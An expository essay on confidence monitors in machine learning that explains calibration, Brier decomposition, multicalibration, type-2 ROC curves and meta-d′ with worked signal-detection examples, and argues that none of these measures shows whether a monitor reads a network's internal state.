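# Calibration, metacognitive sensitivity and whether a confidence monitor tracks a network's internal states

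## The question, and four monitors to test it on

For each input, many machine-learning systems produce an answer and a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The part that produces the number is a *confidence head* or, more generally, a *monitor*. Engineers add one so that a system can act alone on the answers that score high and pass the rest to a person. Psychologists study the corresponding ability in people, which they call metacognition. They ask someone to make a simple judgement, such as whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right, and then ask how confident the person is. Researchers now use several methods from this work on networks.

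Suppose a monitor's confidence is usually high when the network's answer is right and low when it is wrong. There are two possible explanations. Confidence may depend on the *first-order processing*, the computation that turned the input into the answer, and so be low when that computation ended in a near tie. Or the monitor may make its own estimate from the input and score the answer against it. Similarly, an examiner can doubt a pupil's sum because the pupil hesitated, or because the examiner worked out the sum and got a different total. Both methods catch mistakes, but redoing the sum reveals nothing about how the pupil arrived at the answer.

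### A head on the network, or a network of its own

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, built a typical confidence head. They trained an image classifier in the usual way, froze it, and attached a small network called ConfidNet to its penultimate layer, whose values (the "features") the last layer converts into a probability for each class. The probability of the winning class is commonly used as a measure of confidence, but it tends to be high even for errors because it is always the largest of the class probabilities. ConfidNet instead learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. The label identifies that class during training, but afterwards the head has to estimate the probability from the features. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the chance that a right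 answer outscored a wrong one rose from 91.5% with the winning-class probability to 92.1% with ConfidNet. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), kept the design and found that a deeper head did no better.

Such a head takes the classifier's own features as input, but that does not show that its confidence depends on the classifier's decision. The features contain more information about the image than the last layer uses, so the head can use them to judge the image independently. Training rewards the head for using any information about the true class, wherever it comes from. Corbière and colleagues then copied the layers that compute the features and tuned the copy for confidence alone, leaving the original to classify. This slightly improved the head's ability to pick out errors (on one measure, from 72.7% to 73.7% on the harder CIFAR-100 photographs). After this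 step, the head no longer receives the features behind the classifier's answer, because it and the copied layers form a separate network that computes confidence from the image.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, apply the head design to a language model. They froze a model with two billion parameters, had it answer questions, and fitted a linear head to its final-layer state at the end of each answer. A right answer outscored a wrong one about 87% of the time. They also trained "metamodels" that receive only the text of the passage, question and answer, because many commercial models do not expose their internal states. The best metamodel reached 80%.

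That gap might mean that the head picks up something inside the model that the text lacks. It could also arise because the final-layer state is a rich encoding of the text, while the metamodels received the passage, question and answer as three separately encoded summaries, which are hard to check against one another. The result is narrow, since about 98% of the answers came from one dataset, SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer. On the 164 validation questions from the other dataset, the head scored only 62%, with an uncertainty range of 53% to 70%.

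Other monitors take no input from the system they monitor. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) wanted a small drone to detect, while flying through a forest, when its vision was unreliable. Its perception software estimated distances from a single camera and used them to predict which candidate flight paths would end in a collision. A separate network took the same video, including the motion between frames, and produced a failure score. To train it, the team compared the software's collision predictions with those from a more reliable stereo camera. A score above 0.5 triggered emergency manoeuvres. Daftry and colleagues call this introspection, and their definition of the word mentions a robot's "current state", although the network receives nothing from the perception software. They consider that an advantage because the same method can then be used with any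 vision system.

This family was recognised by 2019, when *Did You Miss the Sign?*, a paper on traffic-sign detectors, divided failure predictors into those that examine a vision system's output and separate systems that work from its input. *LLM Router* (2026) presents a related method for choosing among language models before any of them has answered. One model, the "encoder", processes the query, and a small network converts the encoder's internal activations into a probability of success for each candidate model. The candidates can include closed commercial models. The method uses internal states, but they can belong to a different model from the one whose errors it predicts.

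The drone's network and the router don't receive the answer, so they can only estimate how hard an input is for the system they monitor. The text-only metamodels receive both the passage and the answer and can compare the two.

### Why the difference matters

Higher-order theorists of consciousness, such as David Rosenthal and William Lycan, hold roughly that a mental state is conscious when the same system also has a state that represents it. A network with a confidence head can look like a simple candidate because one part of it rates the work of another, but it can predict its errors well without having any state about another state. The states in the drone's network, for example, are about the forest. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) make the same point about people and animals in *Metacognition*. Rating one's confidence in a choice is behaviour about behaviour, but the rating may rest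 only on information about the stimulus.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the confidence to infer what happened inside the network, or to describe the network as monitoring itself. An engineer who only wants to catch errors may be able to ignore it.

### What it means to track a state

One experiment separates the two explanations. Hold the input fixed, change the state of the first-order processing, and record the confidence. A monitor *tracks* the first-order state if its confidence then changes in the appropriate direction: up when the change gives the answer better support, down when it gives it less. A monitor that works only from the input has nothing to respond to, because the input has stayed the same. (In a network without internal randomness the input fixes every state, so the experimenter has to reach in and make the change.)

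The clause about direction excludes monitors that only detect unusual states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably. A confidence head built the same way would lower its confidence whenever the network's state was unusual, even if the disturbance had made the answer better supported, so it would fail the definition.

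Tracking is a causal relation, and a weaker one than higher-order theorists want. Singh and colleagues point out that a program that detects a sentence's sentiment from a model's hidden states also depends on those states, but nobody takes this to show that the model represents its own representations. Tracking is still worth testing for, because a monitor that lacks it is a poor candidate for any stronger relation.

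### Evidence, criterion and d′

An artificial example makes these ideas exact. It needs a little signal detection theory, the standard account in psychology of decisions under noise.

Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, d = +1 or d = −1. Processing the input produces a single number x, the *decision variable*, which determines the answer. Because the processing is noisy, x varies even for the same input. It follows a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1, written N(d, 1). x tends to have the same sign as d, but the distributions for the two classes overlap, so any rule for answering will make some errors.

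The classifier answers +1 when x is above a cut-off, the *criterion*, and −1 when x is below it. With the criterion at 0, the answer a is the sign of x. The classifier then gets an input of class +1 right whenever the noise is above −1, which has a probability of 84.1%. By symmetry, its accuracy on class −1 is the same.

Accuracy depends on both the position of the criterion and how well the evidence separates the classes. *d′* ("d-prime") measures only the separation. It is the distance between the means of the two curves divided by their common standard deviation, which here is (1 − (−1))/1 = 2. A researcher who cannot observe x can still recover d′ from the proportion of +1 answers for each class. They convert each proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies, then subtract one value from the other. With the criterion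 at 0, the proportions are 84.1% and 15.9%, which convert to 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. If the criterion moves to 0.5, the classifier answers +1 less often, for 69.1% of class +1 and 6.7% of class −1. Accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the proportions convert to 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2.

### The four monitors

The notation follows Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), which compares models of how people arrive at confidence. The classifier is the same throughout, with its criterion at 0, but the monitors receive different inputs.

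The *readout* receives x itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class +1 against class −1 are the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at x:

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

The natural logarithm of these odds, the *log-odds*, is 2x. Since the answer always has the sign of x, the log-odds that it is right are 2|x|, and the readout's confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|))

This gives 55% at x = 0.1, 88% at x = 1 and 98% at x = 2. No monitor can extract more information from x than this.

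The *noisy readout* receives the answer and a degraded copy of the decision variable, r = x + e, where e is fresh normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can picture a signal that deteriorates on its way from one part of a network to another. If the monitor makes the best use of both, the log-odds that the answer is right are

ar + ln[ Φ((ar + 1)/√2) / Φ((ar − 1)/√2) ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The term ar is the evidence about the class in r. The logarithm is what the answer adds, because the answer gives the sign of x exactly and r gives it only approximately.

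The *re-estimator* has no connection to x. It processes the same input separately and obtains its own sample y from N(d, 1), with noise independent of the noise in x. It also receives the classifier's answer. Its sample contributes 2ay to the log-odds. Because the classifier is 84.1% accurate, the answer contributes ln(0.841/0.159), or 1.67, for a total of 2ay + 1.67. When y is 0 and favours neither class, confidence is 84%. It drops below 50% only when y is more than 0.83 from 0 on the side opposite the answer. The re-estimator predicts errors well because it adds a second sample of evidence as good as the classifier's own, whereas the readout can only reuse the original sample.

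The *constant* outputs 84.1% for every answer. It cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, but that figure exactly matches the long-run share of right answers. Alves and Vermeersch include such a constant in their comparison. Its calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency) is zero, lower than that of any of their real methods.

The readout, the noisy readout and the re-estimator are special cases of a general model in Fleming and Daw. Its main settings are the noise in the monitor's evidence and the correlation between that evidence and x within a class. This correlation is 1 for the readout, about 0.71 for the noisy readout and 0 for the re-estimator.

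The label "second-order" can mislead because researchers use it differently. Fleming and Daw call the readout a *first-order* model because one variable determines both the answer and the confidence. In their *second-order* models, confidence is an inference about the decision system, based on the answer and a separate but related sample. The re-estimator therefore counts as second-order by their definition, although it takes nothing from the decision variable. Singh and colleagues use the term much more strictly, for a computation that represents the system's own first-order states. Fleming and colleagues call a confidence rating second-order behaviour simply because it concerns an earlier response.

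### One trial, with the decision variable moved

Suppose an input of class +1 has x = 0.3, so the answer is +1, which is correct by a small margin. The noise in the noisy readout is −0.3, and the re-estimator's sample is y = 0.5. If x is raised to 1.3 while the input, the noise and y stay the same, the answer is still +1.

| Monitor | What it receives | Log-odds that the answer is right | Confidence at x = 0.3 | Confidence at x = 1.3 |
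|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | x | 2ax | 65% | 93% |
| Noisy readout | r = x + e, and the answer | ar + ln[Φ((ar + 1)/√2) / Φ((ar − 1)/√2)] | 76% | 83% |
| Re-estimator | its own sample y, and the answer | 2ay + 1.67 | 94% | 94% |
| Constant | nothing | 1.67 | 84% | 84% |

The readout and the noisy readout both track the decision variable, but the noisy one tracks it more weakly. The re-estimator gives the highest confidence in this correct answer and does not respond to the change.

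The definition of tracking needs one refinement, because a test for tracking has to hold the answer fixed as well as the input. Suppose x moves from 0.3 to −0.3 instead. The answer flips to −1. The readout stays at 65%, since x is as far from the criterion as before. The re-estimator drops from 94% to 66%, because its sample now disagrees with the answer. Its confidence has changed with the first-order state, and in a sensible direction, but only because the answer changed, which an outside observer can also see.

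## Measuring calibration, and why it cannot identify the source of confidence

Engineers usually test a monitor's calibration first, by checking whether, for example, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. The test needs only the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, so it is easy to run and works on any monitor. But neither fact shows how the monitor arrived at its confidence.

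### From a list of answers to one number

The standard procedure sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. A plot of share right against confidence is called a *reliability diagram*. A perfectly calibrated monitor lies on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the plot into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure:

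ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − f_k|

Here N is the number of answers, n_k the number in bin k, f_k their average confidence and o_k the share that are right. Take 100 invented answers that received only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points underconfident |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 75% | none |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points overconfident |

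The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 79%, 77% of the answers are right, and the ECE drops to 2%, because underconfidence at one end cancels overconfidence at the other. Wide bins therefore tend to make a monitor look better than it is, and very narrow bins tend to make it look worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives every answer a slightly different score close to 80%, and each answer gets its own bin. Accuracy in each bin is then either 0% or 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 20 points for the 80% of answers that are right and about 80 points for the rest. The ECE comes out near 32%, even though the monitor has no calibration error. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. An ECE computed with other bins, or on a much smaller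 sample, is not comparable with theirs.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend the split to psychologists. With o for the overall share of right answers, it reads:

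Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Reliability is calibration error again, squared, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers differs from one level of confidence to another. Uncertainty depends only on the system's accuracy, and the monitor cannot change it. (The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.)

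For the invented answers, reliability is 0.0060, resolution is 0.0056 and uncertainty is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771, which gives a Brier score of 0.1775. A monitor that gave 77% confidence to every answer would score 0.1771, slightly better than the first monitor, even though it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Fleming and Lau give an opposite example. A person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and rates every right answer 90% and every wrong one 80%. Calibration is poor, with a reliability term of 0.262, yet the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Resolution is 0.24, the maximum the formula allows here, although Fleming and Lau say that more varied ratings would raise it further. Resolution depends on which answers share a rating, not on the numbers used as ratings.

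### Four calibrated monitors

The readout, the noisy readout, the re-estimator and the constant are all perfectly calibrated, because each outputs the correct probability that the answer is right given the information it receives. Whenever one of them outputs 70%, the probability of a right answer given its information is 70%, so in the long run 70% of those answers are right. This holds for any kind of information, and also for a monitor that receives none.

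If there is no calibration error, the reliability term is zero, so the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution. The classifier's accuracy of 84.1% sets the uncertainty at 0.1335.

| Monitor | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.1335 |
| Noisy readout | 0 | 0.0065 | 0.1270 |
| Readout | 0 | 0.0211 | 0.1124 |
| Re-estimator | 0 | 0.0621 | 0.0714 |

The ECE column does not distinguish the four monitors. The other two columns do, but they rank the monitors by how informative their confidence is about errors, and the re-estimator ranks first because it has a second sample of evidence. High resolution is therefore not evidence that a monitor is connected to the decision variable x.

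A particular value of resolution would not identify the readout either. If the re-estimator's own sample becomes noisier, and its formula accounts for the extra noise, it stays calibrated while its resolution falls smoothly towards that of the constant. At some level of noise, its resolution is exactly 0.0211. It then agrees with the readout on all three measures, even though only the readout receives x.

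### Repairing calibration from outside

Calibration is also easy to change after training. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were far too confident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade earlier. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the loss only by raising the network's confidence, which keeps rising even after it no longer matches accuracy on new images.

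Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, uses one number. A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each class (a "logit") and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T first, so that the confidence becomes

max over k of exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal and lowers the confidence. The engineer chooses T using labelled examples held out from training. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For a 110-layer network on the CIFAR-100 photographs, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing how the network processed any image. The confidence still came from the same scores.

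The same repair works on the invented answers. Replace 55% with 65% and 95% with 85%, and the ECE falls from 6% to zero. Resolution stays at 0.0056. A rescaling of this kind is *monotone*: it changes the values but keeps the answers in the same order, and so it also leaves the type-2 area unchanged, a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. What the rescaling adds is a fact about the long-run match between scores and outcomes, which anyone with a list of past results could supply. (With two classes, temperature scaling is always monotone in the confidence. With more classes it can reorder inputs, because an answer with one close rival and an answer with many distant ones lose confidence at different rates. Even then it uses only scores that the network had already computed.)

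*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares the ECEs of model families both before and after temperature scaling, because a difference in the general level of confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

### A faithful readout with the wrong beliefs

Even a monitor with full access can be badly calibrated. The readout's formula, with log-odds of 2|x|, is correct when the noise in x has a variance of 1. If the readout were built on the false assumption that the variance is 0.5, its log-odds would be 4|x|. At x = 1, the monitor would then give a confidence of 98%, although only 88% of such answers are right. Its average confidence would be 92% against an accuracy of 84%, and its ECE would be about 7.5%.

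This monitor still computes its confidence from x alone. Its confidence rises as x moves away from the criterion, and it ranks the answers in the same order as the correct readout does. The false belief has exactly the same effect as a wrong temperature, and dividing the log-odds by 2 corrects it. An engineer who looked only at ECE, though, would prefer the constant.

Fleming and Daw simulated the effect in their second-order model. They fixed the true standard deviation of the noise at 1.5 for the decision variable and 1 for the monitor's sample, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. They then varied the monitor's assumed value for each of these three quantities, one at a time, and plotted accuracy at ten levels of confidence. Modest errors in any of the assumed values bent the curve away from the diagonal, producing the kinds of over- or underconfidence seen in experiments with people.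 Miscalibration may therefore reflect a mistaken assumption about noise even when the monitor's evidence is good.

### The stated confidence of language models

Language models can state their confidence in words, but this stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had models answer MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and then give the percentage chance that the answer was correct. The ECE was 16.0% for both Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B. A second method, which asks the model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "yes" as the confidence, did worse, with ECEs of 21.9% for Llama3.1-8B and 19.7% for Gemma3-27B. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the second method gave ECEs of 35.2% for Llama3.1-8B and 33.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

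Xiao and colleagues also trained a separate model, based on Qwen3-8B, on records of which answers eight language models had got right. It received the question, the response and the name of the model that had answered, but none of that model's internal states. On MMLU its ECE was 2.3% for Llama3.1-8B's answers and 2.9% for Gemma3-27B's.

The comparison is uneven, because the outside model was trained on thousands of graded answers and the two models stated their confidence without any such training. It does not show that the two models lack information about their own errors. The gap in ECE could come largely from how that information is mapped to a percentage, which recalibration corrects. The figures also may not carry over to larger models, since both of these are fairly small open ones. But the result does show that well-calibrated confidence in a language model's answers need not come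 from inside the model.

### Asking for calibration within groups

Defenders of calibration can reasonably argue that a monitor should be calibrated within every relevant group, because an average over all answers is too weak a test. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. 60% of the group do have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do, so the score is wrong for each person.

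The *grouping loss* measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases with the same score. Let Q be the true probability for an individual case and C the average of Q over all cases with that case's score. For the Brier score in a problem with two outcomes, the grouping loss is the average of (Q − C)². Recalibration does not reduce it, because cases that shared a score still share one afterward.

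The grouping loss cannot be computed directly because Q is unknown, but a lower bound can. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated one for 15 vision networks. They took images to which a network had given similar confidence and used a decision tree on its penultimate layer to split them into regions. They then compared the share of right answers between regions, correcting for chance differences and for the width of the confidence bins. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most networks had a substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. On the standard ImageNet photographs, the study found little or none. A language model that sorted questions by topic likewise had a grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but no sign of one on familiar topics.

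Inputs can also be grouped by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, which a single overall ECE would hide.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration* as a standard of fairness. In its example, a bank gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may match the community's average, but it is unfair to the members who would repay. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, inside every group. The groups may overlap, and the collection can include every group that a given class of computations can identify.

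Checking calibration within groups of inputs rules out many constant confidence reports. If a classifier is right on 98% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones, and the two are equally common, a constant report of 84% is calibrated overall but too low for sharp images and too high for blurred ones. The check does not rule out the constant in the running example, because every input there is equally hard and 84.1% is correct for any group defined by the input alone.

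A genuine readout can also fail the test. Suppose the noise in x has a standard deviation of 0.5 for sharp images and 1 for blurred ones, and the readout receives x but no information about which kind of image produced it. At x = 0.5, the most accurate confidence it can report is 86%, although 98% of the answers are right for sharp images with that value and 73% for blurred ones. A re-estimator that detects the blur could report more accurate confidence for both kinds of image.

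### Groups defined by the hidden state

A more direct version of the reply defines the groups by the network's internal state, x. On this version, confidence that is right at every value of x must depend on x. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) partly takes this approach with language models that choose the better of two responses. It corrects their confidence using groups formed from a *latent representation*, a list of numbers that encodes the input, instead of the usual visible features such as topic. The correction limits the remaining bias in any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from those numbers.

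This test does separate the monitors in the running example. In about a tenth of trials, x falls within 0.2 of the criterion, and only 55% of those answers are right. On these trials, the readout's confidence also averages 55%, while the constant stays at 84%. The re-estimator averages 71% because it uses the answer's usual accuracy and cannot detect that x was close to the criterion.

The noisy readout, however, averages 77%. Its confidence in the near ties is further from the truth than the re-estimator's, even though it tracks x and the re-estimator does not. Failing this test therefore cannot show that a monitor lacks access to the decision variable.

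Passing the test doesn't show that the monitor is connected to the network either. A re-estimator with a much cleaner sample, with a standard deviation of 0.25, passes without ever receiving x. Its sample points to the wrong class only about once in 30,000 trials, so comparing the sample with the answer nearly always settles whether the answer is right. Among the near ties, confidence is close to 100% for the 55% of answers that are right and close to 0% for the rest, so the average is 55%, which matches the accuracy. Average confidence also matches accuracy at every other value of x.

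Multicalibration cannot identify the source of confidence because its definition constrains only a predictor's estimates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor which gives the true probabilities, given the available information, is multicalibrated for every collection of groups. A predictor close enough to it also passes, however it computes its estimates. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that in the limiting case, where the groups single out every input, a multicalibrated predictor must give the exact probability for each one. A good enough re-estimator can meet even this requirement.

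Most trained classifiers have no internal randomness when they run, which makes this easier still, because any group defined by the hidden state is also a group of inputs. A separate copy of the classifier could compute x from the input, apply the readout's formula and match the readout's confidence on every answer.

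## Measuring sensitivity with type-2 ROC curves and meta-d'

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors, as the constant shows. The next test therefore measures *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call the judgement about the stimulus the type-1 task and the judgement about one's own answer the type-2 task. Their basic tool for the type-2 task is the *type-2 ROC*, a curve drawn from the confidence and correctness of each answer.

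### Building the curve from the readout

The readout's confidence rises with the distance of x from 0. An answer counts as "high confidence" if its confidence is above a chosen threshold. The *hit rate* is the share of right answers that are high confidence, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong answers that are high confidence.

If the threshold is at a distance of 1, where the readout's confidence is 88%, an answer to an input of class +1 is right and confident when x exceeds 1. This happens on half the trials, because x has a mean of 1. Since 84.1% of answers are right, the hit rate is 0.500/0.841, or 0.59. An answer is wrong and confident when x falls below −1, which happens on 2.3% of trials. Since 15.9% of answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate is 0.023/0.159, or 0.14. Class −1 has the same two rates by symmetry.

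Other thresholds give other points:

| Distance of x from 0 | Confidence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| above 0.5 | above 73% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| above 1 | above 88% | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| above 1.5 | above 95% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| above 2 | above 98% | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The type-2 ROC plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 92.1% for ConfidNet and the 87% for Alves and Vermeersch's linear head are such areas. The constant gives every answer the same confidence, so its area is 0.5.

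For the readout, the area has an exact formula. Draw two trials at random and measure the evidence on each so that positive values point to the true class. Each value then comes from a normal distribution with mean d′/2 and standard deviation 1. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one has the higher confidence exactly when the two values add up to more than 0. The sum is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2), and this includes the cases in which both answers are right, which have probability Φ(d′/2)². Subtracting those cases and dividing by the probability that exactly one answer is right gives

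area = [Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/2)²] / [2 × Φ(d′/2) × (1 − Φ(d′/2))]

With d′ = 2 this is (0.921 − 0.708)/0.267, or 0.80.

### Why areas from unequal systems do not compare

The formula contains only d′. Although the readout makes the best possible use of x, its area is 0.66 at d′ = 1, 0.80 at d′ = 2 and 0.90 at d′ = 3. The area rises because errors on an easier task mostly fall close to the criterion. At d′ = 2, x lies on average 0.53 from the criterion when the answer is wrong and 1.29 when it is right. At d′ = 3, the distances are 0.44 and 1.64, so right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart. A system that guesses has d′ = 0 and is right only by chance, so no reading of x can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

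A worse monitor can therefore have a larger raw area. Suppose one network has d′ = 3 and a monitor with an area of 0.85, and another has d′ = 2 and an ideal readout with an area of 0.80. The first monitor has the larger area but uses only part of the evidence in its network's decision variable, while the ideal readout uses all of it. The area also depends on the type-1 criterion. Comparing two monitors on the same set of answers avoids the problem, because d′ and the criterion are then the same for both.

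An older measure, *type-2 d′*, applies the ordinary d′ formula to the two type-2 rates. Fleming and Lau reject it because it assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The readout breaks this assumption because its right and wrong answers come from the two parts of a normal distribution cut at the criterion, neither of which is normal. With the rates in the table, type-2 d′ rises from 1.12 with the threshold at 0.5 to 1.30 at 1 and 1.50 at 2, although the monitor is the same and the measure is meant to be independent of the threshold.

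### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure in 2012, *meta-d′*, that takes accuracy into account. If the evidence is normally distributed, d′ and the criterion determine the whole type-2 ROC of an ideal readout. Reversing this calculation gives meta-d′, the d′ at which an ideal readout would have produced the monitor's actual type-2 ROC.

Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so we can divide it by d′ to get the *M-ratio*, which is 1 for the readout and 0 for the constant. The noisy readout has an area of about 0.67. An ideal readout would reach that area at d′ = 1.08, so the noisy readout has a meta-d′ of 1.08 and an M-ratio of about 0.54. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) simulated a similar case, with d′ = 2 and noise added to the evidence after the decision, and recovered a ratio of about 0.64.

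Some researchers instead report the difference, meta-d′ − d′. The ratio can take extreme values when d′ is close to 0, and using either the difference or the logarithm of the ratio avoids this. But the difference can make a monitor appear to get worse as the task gets easier. For example, a monitor that always loses a fifth of the evidence has a difference of −0.2 at d′ = 1 and −0.6 at d′ = 3.

### How the fit works

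Matching areas is a shortcut. The usual procedure fits the counts of confidence ratings directly. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 4.

First, count how often each rating occurred for each combination of true class and answer. Calculate d′ and the criterion c from the answers alone. Next, choose a trial value of meta-d′ and place two bell curves that far apart, with the criterion in the same relative position as in the data (the same c/d′). Three further boundaries on each side of the criterion divide the line into ratings. The model then predicts how often each rating should occur, given the class and the answer:

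P(rating | class, answer) = area of the class's curve between the rating's boundaries / area of that curve on the answer's side of the criterion

The division removes the information about how often the answer was right, so meta-d′ depends only on how the ratings are distributed within right and wrong answers. The likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of the number of times its rating occurred. A computer searches for the values of meta-d′ and the six boundaries that maximize this likelihood.

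With only two ratings and an unbiased criterion, the fit reduces to two equations. Write m for half of meta-d′ and t for the boundary between low and high confidence:

hit rate = Φ(m − t) / Φ(m)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−m − t) / Φ(−m)

The readout's rates at the threshold of 1 are 0.594 and 0.143. The solution is m = 1 and t = 1, so meta-d′ is 2, the same as d′. The readout has the same meta-d′ at any other threshold.

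### The word "hierarchical"

The fit needs many trials. With few, some ratings never occur on errors, and researchers traditionally add a small number to every count to avoid zeros, which can bias the result. Fleming introduced a Bayesian version that doesn't need this correction. It assumes that each person's log M-ratio comes from a distribution shared by the group, and it estimates that distribution and the individual values together. This moves the estimate for someone with little data towards the group's average. In Fleming's simulations, this method did better than the older fits when data were scarce.

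The method's full name is hierarchical Bayesian estimation. "Hierarchical" here describes the statistical structure, in which values are grouped by person and people belong to groups. Psychologists also use "hierarchical model" in an unrelated sense, for the noisy readout, in which one stage of processing passes a degraded signal to a later stage. A good fit with hierarchical estimation is no evidence that confidence comes from a later stage, and the software will return an M-ratio for the re-estimator just as it does for the readout. For a single network on a single task there is no group, so only the Bayesian part of the method applies.

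### The re-estimator's score

The re-estimator never receives x, and its confidence rises with ay, the agreement between its own sample and the answer. ay follows N(1, 1) when the answer is right and N(−1, 1) when it is wrong. A right answer therefore gets higher confidence than a wrong one with probability Φ(2/√2), so the area under the type-2 ROC curve is 0.92. An ideal readout would need d′ = 3.30 to match that area, so the M-ratio is 1.65, well above that of a monitor that reads the decision variable perfectly.

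An M-ratio above 1 shows that the monitor has evidence that the decision did not use. But the re-estimator does not always score above 1. If the standard deviation of the noise in its sample rises from 1 to 1.68, its area falls to Φ(2/(1.68 × √2)), which is again 0.80.

| Monitor | Receives x? | Type-2 area | Meta-d′, by matching areas | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
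| Noisy readout | with added noise | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Readout | yes | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimator, noise 1.68 | no | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimator, noise 1 | no | 0.92 | 3.30 | 1.65 |

Setting the noise to about 3.16 would lower the re-estimator's area to 0.67, the same as the noisy readout's. A monitor with no connection to the decision can match any score that a readout can get, because sensitivity measures only how much information a monitor's confidence carries about whether the answer is correct, and both kinds of monitor can carry the same amount.

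This affects how to read an M-ratio below 1. Fleming and Lau explain a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence available for the decision, which is right for a noisy readout. A re-estimator doesn't have access to that evidence, so it can have the same M-ratio because its own sample is poor.

The two monitors with an area of 0.80 have different curves. At a false-alarm rate of 0.14, the readout's hit rate is 0.59 and the re-estimator's is 0.55, and at higher false-alarm rates the order reverses. Someone who knew that all the noise was normally distributed could tell the monitors apart by the shapes of their curves, but nobody knows the distribution of a trained network's noise in advance. If the classifier has no internal randomness, a separate copy of it would also produce exactly the same curve as the readout.

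### How far to trust an M-ratio

For the readout, the M-ratio is 1 wherever the threshold lies, because meta-d′ assumes that confidence is produced the way the readout produces it. For other monitors, the M-ratio can change with the threshold. Suppose the re-estimator gives only two ratings. If "high" means a confidence above 97.5%, solving the two equations gives an M-ratio of 1.40. A threshold of 84% gives 1.60, and one of 42% gives 1.95, although the monitor's evidence is the same and only its use of the scale has changed. Matching the whole area under the type-2 ROC curve gives 1.65, which is one of several possible summaries.

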